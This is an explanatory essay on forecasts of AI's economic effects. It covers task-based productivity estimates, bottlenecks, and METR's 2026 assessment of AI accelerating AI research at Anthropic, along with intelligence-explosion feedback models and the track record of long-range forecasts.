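Acemoglu estimates that AI would affect about 4.6% of the economy and cut costs there by about 15%, raising total factor productivity (TFP) by about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, which compares rival estimates, lists his gain as 0.66%, with a labour share of 53.5%. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the studies behind it had tested AI on fairly easy tasks. His lower estimate is roughly 0.55% (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*). GDP would rise by more than TFP because firms would also invest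 more. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his range for the GDP gain as 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade.

All the inputs except the labour share describe AI systems of 2023 or earlier. The ratings counted a task as exposed if AI could halve the time it takes without lowering quality. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) explains that exposure refers to current capabilities. The 23% is the share of vision tasks that American firms could profitably automate at the costs of the time. The 27% is the average of a 40% gain for people doing writing tasks with ChatGPT and a 14% gain for customer service staff in their first month with an AI assistant. The customer service gain later settled at about 25%. Acemoglu held these numbers fixed for ten years, in effect forecasting that AI's capabilities and costs would not change.

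The easiest input to update is the 23%, because the researchers who calculated it also worked out how it would change as AI became cheaper. If costs fall by 22% a year, firms can profitably automate about 50% of the tasks after ten years. If costs halve every year, the share is about 80%. Here is Acemoglu's calculation with one input changed at a time, and then with three:

| Change | TFP gain over ten years |
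|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| 50% of exposed tasks are profitable | 1.5% |
| 80% of exposed tasks are profitable | 2.5% |
| 60% of GDP is exposed | 2.1% |
| The average saving is 40% | 1.0% |
| 60% exposed, 50% profitable and a 40% saving | 6.8% |

The last row is the main estimate from Aghion and Bunel's *AI and Growth* (2024). They differ from Acemoglu by a factor of 1.5 to 3 on each of three inputs, and because the formula multiplies the inputs, their estimate is almost ten times as high. The 60% is the weakest of their changes. It comes from a study that rated the abilities jobs require instead of the tasks, and Aghion and Bunel had to assume that the exposed share of GDP was about the same. Their objection to a fixed 23% is much stronger. Computing costs may fall by more than half each year, since a sixfold annual gain in efficiency would cut the computing needed for a given capability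 by 83% a year. But firms also have to pay people to connect an AI system to their records and check its work, and those costs fall more slowly.

Aghion and Bunel checked their estimate against the gains from two earlier technologies. Annual growth in labour productivity rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe when electricity spread through industry in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom of 1996 to 2007. Their figure for AI, 0.68 points a year, is slightly below the gain from computers and about half the gain from electricity.

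### Models in which AI keeps improving

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measured how much more productive consultants, analysts and managers became with better language models, and projected the improvement forward. It put the average gain on exposed tasks over the next decade at 175% and multiplied:

$$0.199 \times 1.751 \times 0.57 \approx 0.20$$

This 20% is nearly 30 times Acemoglu's estimate, but better models account for only part of the difference. The calculation omits the profitability term. It also uses a productivity gain where the formula needs a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. Someone who becomes 2.75 times as productive does the same work at 36% of the old cost, a saving of 64%. Using that saving lowers the result to 7.2%, and restoring Acemoglu's 23% profitability term lowers it to 1.7%.

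Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, built a fuller model at Anthropic's research institute. In it, AI affects more tasks each year, more firms use it and the savings grow. They ran three scenarios to 2030:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
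| Fall in cost where people use AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Gain in TFP by 2030 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Gain in GDP by 2030 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |

The modest scenario reaches Acemoglu's ten-year gain in six years. In the extreme scenario, GDP is growing by 15% a year by 2030. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) puts the American economy at $44.4 trillion, compared with $33.6 trillion without AI.

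Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some economists who reviewed the model considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible. Again, several inputs that each seem open to debate by a factor of two or three can together change the answer by a factor of about 20, so anyone who quotes a single figure for AI's effect on GDP should also give the inputs.

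Acemoglu's views have changed less than the technology has. In July 2024 he said he would reconsider if AI could automate about 40% of a typical worker's tasks, according to The Irish Times' *Doubts creep in that generative AI can reverse stagnation of western productivity* (2024). That threshold is demanding, since even in the extreme scenario AI does about 30% of all work in 2030, or almost half of cognitive work. In April 2026 he rejected predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that widespread automation would come within a few years, as Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects*. In May he told MIT Technology Review that his view had not changed much, according to a summary by Digital Today. By October he was calling AI "potentially very important and transformative", in an exchange that Gans (2026) collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans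 Exchange on AI*. He also granted that the models have impressive capabilities, but suspected that their training was making them brittle. None of these statements retracts his 2024 estimate, which covered a ten-year period and not what AI might eventually do.

### The work that stays slow

Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes. When some tasks become vastly cheaper, the ones that don't begin to limit the total. Suppose that producing something takes several kinds of work in fixed proportions, and that AI makes a share $s$ of the work $k$ times as fast. Output per worker then rises by a factor of

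$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.2 | 100 |

If AI makes half the work infinitely fast, output at most doubles. Most of that gain comes early, since going from ten times as fast to infinitely fast adds only another 10%. So AI capabilities can grow exponentially on some tasks while the economy barely speeds up. But the same table shows that going from 90% of the work to 99% raises the limit tenfold. A forecaster who had watched bottlenecks hold back growth for years could therefore badly underestimate the effect of speeding up the last few tasks.

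Even the doubling requires workers to switch from the half of the job that AI has taken over to the other half. Some switches, such as from software engineer to electrician, take more than a month. If none of the workers can switch, output doesn't rise at all.

The assumption of fixed proportions is too strict, since people can often buy more of what has become cheap and less of what hasn't. Economists measure this willingness by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is below 1, the ceiling on output is

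$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

Fixed proportions mean that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, $\sigma$, is 0. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which raises the ceiling on output from automating half the work from a factor of two to a factor of four. If $\sigma$ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling, and published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

With $\sigma$ at 0.5, spending also shifts toward the tasks that stay expensive. If tasks that make up half of spending become a hundred times cheaper, their share drops to about 9%. Further improvements in those tasks then add much less to growth, so a forecaster who keeps weighting them at 50% will predict too much growth.

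Moll and Imas (2026) rely partly on this argument in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* They accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. Growth that fast would require, among other things, fast automation throughout the economy, continued high spending on the automated goods, and enough buyers and investment, all at the same time. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. Growth of 4.7% a year would still double an economy in 15 years, while 16.6% a year would make it ten times as large. Moll and Imas suspect that people in AI companies extrapolate from their own surroundings, where work has changed faster than almost anywhere else.

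They stress that nothing in growth theory rules out much faster growth, but they have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They could win the bet even if their argument is wrong, since growth of 12% would still be below the threshold. Economists on the other side worry that AI will speed up research itself, including AI research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites one model in which "weak links" hold back growth and another in which sufficiently fast automation overcomes them.

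### Electric motors

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why electricity took so long to raise productivity. A nineteenth-century factory had one large engine, which turned a long shaft that ran through the building. Belts connected the shaft to the machines, so the machines had to stand along it even when another layout would have suited the work better. When owners first bought electric motors, many used one to turn the same shaft, which saved some fuel but left the factory working much as before.

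The large gains came once each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, which made the assembly line possible. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half. Someone estimating the savings on each task in a factory in 1900 would have counted the value of a cheaper engine but missed the new layout, which was worth far more. They would also have expected the gains much too soon.

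Aghion and Bunel use this history to estimate when AI will raise productivity. Because electricity took about thirty years, they count thirty years from the 1990s, when researchers turned from hand-written rules to statistical learning, and expect the gains in the 2020s. Counting from the release of ChatGPT instead gives 2052. Electricity also spread slowly because factory owners had buildings and steam engines that still worked, and replacing them was expensive. AI, by contrast, reaches offices through computers they already have, and AI agents can write some of the software that a reorganisation requires. That makes a thirty-year wait less likely, though retraining people and reassigning responsibilities may take about as long as before.

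Reorganising can lower productivity before raising it, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm with 100 employees takes ten of them off their usual work for two years to redesign its operations around AI, and output falls by 10%. If the new arrangement then raises output to 25% above the original level, the firm makes up the loss in less than a year. Anyone who measured the firm's productivity during the redesign would have found that AI had lowered it. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr (2026) cited evidence that manufacturing firms have followed this path after adopting new technology, at least those that survived the losses.

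The J-curve makes poor early results hard to interpret, and optimists can use it to explain away any disappointing figure. It can still be tested, because if it is right, firms that reorganised around AI first should pull ahead of similar firms within a few years.

### Tasks nobody listed

Acemoglu's estimate counts savings on tasks that people were doing when the researchers compiled their list. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that he sets aside two further sources of growth in his own theory without good reason. AI can improve work that machines already do, as when a better algorithm gives better search results on the same computers. It can also create new tasks. Acemoglu replies that nobody yet knows what those tasks will be.

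That was also true of earlier technologies. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 worked in occupations that did not exist in 1940, and no forecaster in 1940 could have listed them. Anthropic gives the example of nursing, where nobody monitored patients remotely 30 years ago. Leaving new tasks out of a forecast amounts to predicting that there will be none. A better estimate would add new tasks at some historical average rate and account for the possibility that AI might do many of them too. In their extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues assume that AI creates almost no new cognitive work for people.

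The number of jobs is even harder to predict from a list of tasks, because it depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. If AI makes accountants 25% more productive and people buy 40% more accounting, firms need 12% more accountants. If people buy only 10% more, firms need 12% fewer, even though AI can do the same share of an accountant's tasks.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) made the fullest case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool which people can control and whose effects will spread through the economy over decades, as those of earlier technologies did. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

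Their argument separates stages that forecasters often treat as one. In slides on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method, such as language models, from building products with it, such as a code editor. People then have to adopt the products and finally adapt their work and institutions to them. A benchmark measures only the first stage. A model can score well and still be too unreliable to sell, and a hospital can take years to change its procedures to use a good product. Faster invention does little to shorten the later stages, because their speed depends on people and organisations. They also expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, which fits the long time between the first self-driving test cars and a paid service.

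*AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It objects to inferring from gradual effects that AI continues the pattern of past technologies. A technology could spread slowly for ten years and still end up unlike any other, for example because it can eventually do the adapting as well. Slow early diffusion is evidence about the next few years but little evidence about the ceiling, for much the same reason that early data can't show where an S-curve will level off.

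Moll and Imas also show that one can forecast slow economic change without a low estimate of AI's capabilities. They expect capabilities to keep growing explosively, but forecast moderate economic growth because of bottlenecks and demand alone. This makes the economic part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case stronger than their view that people will remain in control of AI, which needs other evidence.

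### What firms and statistics showed in 2026

So far the economic figures look much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but more than 80% reported that it had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. That is almost 0.5 percentage points a year, about seven times Acemoglu's figure and two-thirds of Aghion and Bunel's, although those forecasts were for TFP and the executives probably had output per worker in mind.

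A firm that counts as using AI may use it very little. Carollo and colleagues found that adoption was growing quickly but that most American firms were using AI lightly or not at all. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, August 2026), which reports on a survey of American executives, also called adoption widespread but shallow. The executives thought AI had made their firms more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived.

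One reason for that gap may be what people do with the time they save. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* raised this point in early 2026. If AI saves an employee two hours in a 40-hour week and the employee spends one of them on other work, output rises by about 2.5% instead of 5%. Profit is an even less direct measure, because when all the firms in an industry adopt the same tool, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits unchanged.

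Baslandze and colleagues also found that the gains came mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. This counts against Acemoglu's method more than his estimate, because his formula measures only cost savings on existing tasks. If executives are right about the source of their gains, the formula omits most of them.

American labour productivity has been growing faster than before the pandemic, but AI may not be the main reason. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, traced most of the improvement since late 2022 to a small group of industries. Productivity grew faster in industries that had adopted more AI, but adoption explained little of the overall change. Carollo and colleagues think the pickup mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. GDP is also a misleading measure of AI's effect on productivity, because building data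 centres adds to GDP immediately, whether or not anybody becomes more productive by using them.

Effects on employment were also small and mixed by mid-2026. Carollo and colleagues saw some evidence of effects on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but not on the labour market as a whole. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity and think most of the transition lies ahead.

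These figures show that AI had not transformed the economy by 2026, but they can't yet distinguish a small eventual effect from a very large one. In Korinek and colleagues' model, almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so weak data in 2026 fit the extreme scenario nearly as well as the modest one. The modest scenario's effect may be undetectable even in 2030, because it adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth, which is less than the usual year-to-year variation. The substantial scenario doubles the normal growth rate, so if it is right, forecasters should see clear signs in the national accounts for 2028 and 2029.

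## Feedback and forecasts decades ahead

Korinek and colleagues' scenarios all stop in 2030. Forecasting further ahead is harder, partly because AI now does some of the research that improves AI. If this help speeds up progress, and faster progress brings more help, extrapolating from past data will underestimate future growth. Forecasts of ten years or more also have a mixed record, whatever their subject.

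### Growth that raises its own growth rate

Suppose that $A$ measures AI capability and that capability grows in proportion to its present level:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA, \qquad A = A_0\,e^{kt}$$

This is exponential growth, and its growth rate stays at $k$ forever. Now suppose that more capable AI also raises the growth rate, so that it equals $kA$ instead of $k$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^2, \qquad A = \frac{A_0}{1 - kA_0 t}$$

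The denominator shrinks to zero at $t = 1/(kA_0)$, so on paper $A$ reaches infinity on a particular date. Here are both curves, starting from 1 with $k = 0.1$ per year:

| Years | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $dA/dt = kA$ | 1 | 1.22 | 1.65 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| $dA/dt = kA^2$ | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |

After two years the curves are only 2% apart. Fitting an exponential to the first two years of the second curve would predict a value of about 3 after 9.9 years, but the true value is 100.

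The second equation can be useful even to people who don't believe capability will become infinite, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working on these models believes it will. The curve may fit well until it gets near some ceiling, as an exponential fits the early part of an S-curve. Suppose that the ceiling is 1,000 and that growth slows in proportion to the remaining room, so that the right-hand side becomes $kA^2(1 - A/1000)$. Capability then reaches 100 only 17 days later than it would without a ceiling, and passes 500 about 18 days after the date on which the second equation gives infinity. In this example, the second equation closely predicts a hundredfold rise that an exponential would miss, although it is wrong about what happens near the ceiling.

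Ord's main point is that AI improves in rounds, and each round takes time because researchers have to design a model, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. He calls the length of a round the generation time, and proves that capability can reach infinity by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough. In an example Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on computers whose speed they keep doubling. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

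If no round can take less than three months, the same process gives only five doublings in four years, a 32-fold gain. After that, speed grows 16-fold a year, which is very fast but only exponential. Ord thinks growth will probably follow a similar path, speeding up as AI takes over the research, settling into a faster exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally levelling off. He therefore suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times. Even if AI research became ten times faster and then sped up no further, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

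### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR looked for this feedback at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

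Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that pace, Anthropic makes almost as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

That interval excludes uncertainty about how to analyse the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this lower figure may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the acceleration look too large, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

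The scores of Anthropic's public models alone would also fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived and no other change of pace. Mowshowitz argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. Including those scores raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

In an explosion, the pace of progress would keep rising, so index scores would curve upward. A one-time doubling of the pace would only make the line steeper, and one year of noisy scores can't distinguish the two. Ord warns that even much better measurements would not settle whether an explosion will happen, because that depends on how the feedback behaves at levels of capability that nobody has reached.

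METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. If that guess is right, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, compared with 1.9 times from all causes together. Outsiders can't check the 80% guess, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it.

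Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double overall progress. Cotra works for METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from more computing as well as better software, so if the growth in computing stays the same, software has to improve much more than twice as fast. With computing growing fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, the required factor $m$ satisfies

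$$\ln 4 + m \ln 6 = 2\,(\ln 4 + \ln 6), \quad \text{so} \quad m \approx 2.8$$

Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of software progress depends on the square root of each, and researchers have to work about eight times as fast ($2.8^2$). Cotra's own range is four to nine. She raises it to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

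Anthropic's staff report a speedup of about that size, but Tadepalli's objections to those reports apply here too. The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour accounted for 30% of the effect and experiments for 70%, researchers would have to work about 30 times as fast. Nobody reports a speedup that large, so either labour accounts for more than 30% or something besides AI caused much of the effect.

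Counting output doesn't help much. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025, but more code doesn't necessarily mean better models. Narayanan points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and thinks AI could make this worse if everybody gets ideas from the same few models. He also expects people to remain a bottleneck, because nobody can specify the work between tasks well enough to hand it over.

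### Whether the loop can sustain itself

People on both sides use the term "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things, as two economists complained in a July note for METR (2026). Ord counts any AI help with AI research. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI that designs and develops its successor by itself, which the company says hasn't happened and isn't inevitable. Everyone in the debate accepts that AI helps with AI research, but they disagree about whether it helps enough to keep progress going without ever more people and chips.

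Economists often model research with an equation that Ord adapts from Charles Jones:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\, L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the efficiency of AI software, $L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ sets the overall pace. The exponent $\lambda$ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the results. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, the labour available is the computing power $C$ multiplied by the software's efficiency, so $L = CA$ and

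$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\, C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

With computing fixed, growth runs away if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, meaning that the extra labour from better software more than makes up for new ideas becoming harder to find. If $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and AI improves at a rising percentage rate. If $\beta$ is 0.8 instead, the exponent is 0.8 and AI keeps improving, but at a falling percentage rate. Nobody can measure $\lambda$ or $\beta$ precisely, and a small error in either can switch the forecast from one outcome to the other.

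Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, divides the same loop into three links. In Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, higher capability gives more research labour, more labour gives more total research effort, and more effort gives higher capability. If a 1% rise in capability gives $a$% more labour, 1% more labour gives $b$% more effort, and 1% more effort over time gives $c$% more capability, the loop sustains itself when

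$$a \times b \times c > 1$$

METR's findings strengthen the link from capability to labour the most. Anthropic's research labour seems to have risen greatly while capability rose by only about two years' worth of earlier progress. Davidson became only slightly more confident in the link from labour to effort, because computing power for experiments could still become a bottleneck. He also thinks the link from effort to capability is a bit stronger than he had thought, since some of the acceleration in late 2025 came from AI becoming easier to improve.

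Davidson argues that someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration can't dismiss all three links. If researchers weren't getting much more done, the same effort must have produced more progress than before, unless some other input, such as hiring or computing for experiments, grew unusually fast. Tadepalli thinks computing for experiments probably did, so this exception may well apply. Davidson concludes that an explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way".

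Ramez Naam made the opposing case in September, before METR's assessment. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he estimated that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His reasons include AI's poor performance on real research compared with benchmarks, and the rapid growth in the resources needed to keep up the pace of progress. He also argues that researchers may need better AI just to maintain that pace as ideas get harder to find.

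If Naam's measure of strength is the product of the three links, he puts it at 0.1 to 0.2. A loop of strength $R$ turns one unit of improvement from outside into

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

so a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 11% to 25% to progress from other causes. METR's estimates imply that AI adds about 70%, which takes a strength of about 0.4. By this rough measure Naam's figure was too low for Anthropic, but the loop was still less than half as strong as it would need to be. The sum assumes that the strength stays constant and that the loop has had time to run its course. The strength is probably rising as AI takes over more of the work, so 0.4 is a poor guide to next year.

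Naam had also argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's findings weaken this argument but don't refute it, because a doubled pace doesn't amount to runaway acceleration. Naam wrote that he could be wrong and that better data were needed, some of which METR has since supplied.

The sceptics' best argument is that research will run short of computing power for experiments. Davidson attributes a strong version of this view to some economists, in which progress can't speed up unless labour and computing power both grow faster. Anthropic's acceleration counts against that version if AI labour caused it. In a more moderate version, which Davidson finds more plausible, AI could make research several times as fast before the shortage of computing power stops any further gain. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis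 of several possible bottlenecks.

If many of the best algorithms help only at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues' findings suggest, automated researchers working with a fixed stock of chips might also never find the next improvement or benefit from it. The case for a period of faster progress is therefore much stronger than the case for an explosion. But even if progress were limited to, say, five times the old pace, ten years of progress would take only two years.

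### Forecasts from decades ago

Errors in trend forecasts grow with time, and people's accuracy over a few years hasn't predicted what they believe about 2100. The only direct evidence about long-range forecasting therefore comes from old forecasts. People have scored several sets of these, with very different results.

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. The list included undersea colonies and artificial moons to light large areas at night. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel judge the list. It judged fewer than half of the forecasts correct and on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications were correct, including widespread business use of computers and two-way pocket phones.

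Albright thought the computing forecasts did well because the underlying trends lasted, with chips getting cheaper and more powerful for decades. That is encouraging for people who extrapolate trends in AI. But Kahn and Wiener listed only innovations they expected to happen, and such a list will score best in whichever field advances fastest, even if the forecasters know no more about that field than about the others. If they had listed innovations they did not expect by 2000, their computing forecasts might have been the least accurate.

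Steady hardware trends also don't show when machines will gain a particular ability. In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would store about a billion digits and play the imitation game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them after five minutes. His storage prediction was roughly right for an ordinary computer in 2000, but machines did not convincingly meet his conversational standard until the language models of the 2020s.

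Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, commissioned a larger study from Arb Research and discussed the results in his essay *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). The study covered predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The researchers marked each prediction as right, wrong or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty on a scale from what was already common knowledge to what no existing trend suggested. Excluding the ambiguous ones, about 44% of the predictions were right. Asimov and Clarke both scored a little under half, and Heinlein about a third.

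Software engineer Dan Luu was much harsher in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022). Luu mostly reviewed well-known professional futurists and found that they were seldom right more than about 10% of the time, with Ray Kurzweil at about 7%. Luu also thought that Arb's grades were too generous. The few futurists who did well usually knew a subject in detail, while those who did badly often relied on a single big idea, such as exponential progress, to predict everything.

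These results differ partly because Luu and Arb judged different people, but the scoring rules also matter a great deal. Suppose a futurist makes 100 predictions, of which 10 come true on time and as stated, 35 come true late or only in part, and 55 fail. A strict judge will give a score of 10%, and a lenient one 45%. The lenient score may be fair for a reader who wants to know what the world will be like, since a prediction of pocket phones is still useful to them if the phones arrive ten years late, but someone deciding when to build a factory needs the strict score.

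Neither percentage measures skill very well. A futurist can get a high score by predicting obvious things, and someone who makes bold predictions can be useful despite being wrong most of the time. Most of these writers also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check whether the things they were surest of came true most often.

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Philip Tetlock and colleagues examined forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997. The experts had estimated the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were more accurate than generalists about nuclear weapons but not about borders, even in the short run. Accuracy also fell faster for borders as the time horizon lengthened.

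Tetlock and colleagues chose borders and nuclear arsenals as subjects because they seldom change, which gives forecasters a fair chance. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens within 25 years is $1 - 0.99^{25}$, or 22%, and a forecaster who knows the historical rate can get close to that figure without understanding much else. AI capability changes far too quickly for this method. Some of its consequences, such as how many countries sign a treaty, may change more slowly, so a forecaster could reasonably be more confident about those.

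These records support forecasting decades ahead where a trend is long and steady or where things seldom change, but they give little support to precise dates for new abilities. Feedback makes such dates even less reliable. A forecaster who is unsure whether the feedback loop's strength is just below or just above 1 can't tell whether growth will stay steady or explode, however good the data on past growth are.

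### Scenarios and scheduled revisions

A single curve cannot represent both possibilities, so many forecasters describe several futures and give each one a probability. These forecasts are most useful when the forecasters also state in advance what evidence would count for or against each future.

The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) describes four possibilities: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If it stalls, AI in 2030 will be about as capable as it was when the OECD wrote the paper. If it accelerates, AI will match or surpass people at most cognitive work. The OECD considered all four plausible.

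"Plausible" fits a 5% chance as well as a 50% chance, so a government can't tell from the word how much to spend on preparing for each future. Adding probabilities solves this and also shows how to respond to news. Suppose that a forecaster chooses as an indicator whether the computing needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls at least sixfold in 2027. With made-up probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

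| Scenario | Probability before | Chance of such a fall in this scenario | Probability after such a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Slows | 30% | 30% | 16% |
| Continues | 40% | 70% | 50% |
| Accelerates | 20% | 90% | 32% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two before it, divided by the sum of all four products. The indicator nearly rules out a stall but does little to separate "continues" from "accelerates", so the forecaster needs another indicator for that, such as whether the yearly fall is getting larger. Choosing the third-column percentages beforehand makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

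People can still disagree about whether an indicator named in advance has been met. Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for dramatic acceleration at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that it already had. Both positions are compatible with an estimate of 1.9 and a range of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic also has an early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed that threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. A better indicator would specify the measure, the method of analysis and how certain the result has to be.

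The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, aims to revise its forecasts every quarter and explains each change. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Time horizons were doubling faster than the group had assumed, and Kokotajlo now thought such a system would need an 80% horizon of one year, down from three.

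In August the forecast dates moved only slightly earlier, but the method changed. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added forecasts based on how much AI was speeding up programmers and on AI companies' revenue.

Then METR published its assessment. In August, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of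 the forecasters, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but the methods overlap, and several rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic reports about itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The group deserves credit for publishing its reasons and admitting that its model had failed. But all three of its revisions in 2026 moved the dates earlier. Forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they can, they should revise now. Three revisions in the same direction could be chance, since three fair coin flips all match a quarter of the time. A longer run would suggest that the group was reacting too slowly to the evidence.

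Scenario sets can't include a future that nobody thought of. The OECD's four scenarios differ mainly in how fast capability grows, but AI could also become extremely capable while governments restrict its use, or advance rapidly in mathematics and barely at all in work that needs judgement. A set that covers such possibilities soon becomes too large to use easily, since three independent questions with four answers each give 64 combinations. Adding detail to a scenario also makes it seem more likely, even though it lowers the actual probability. A scenario with ten independent developments, each with an 80% chance, has an 11% chance of coming true in full.

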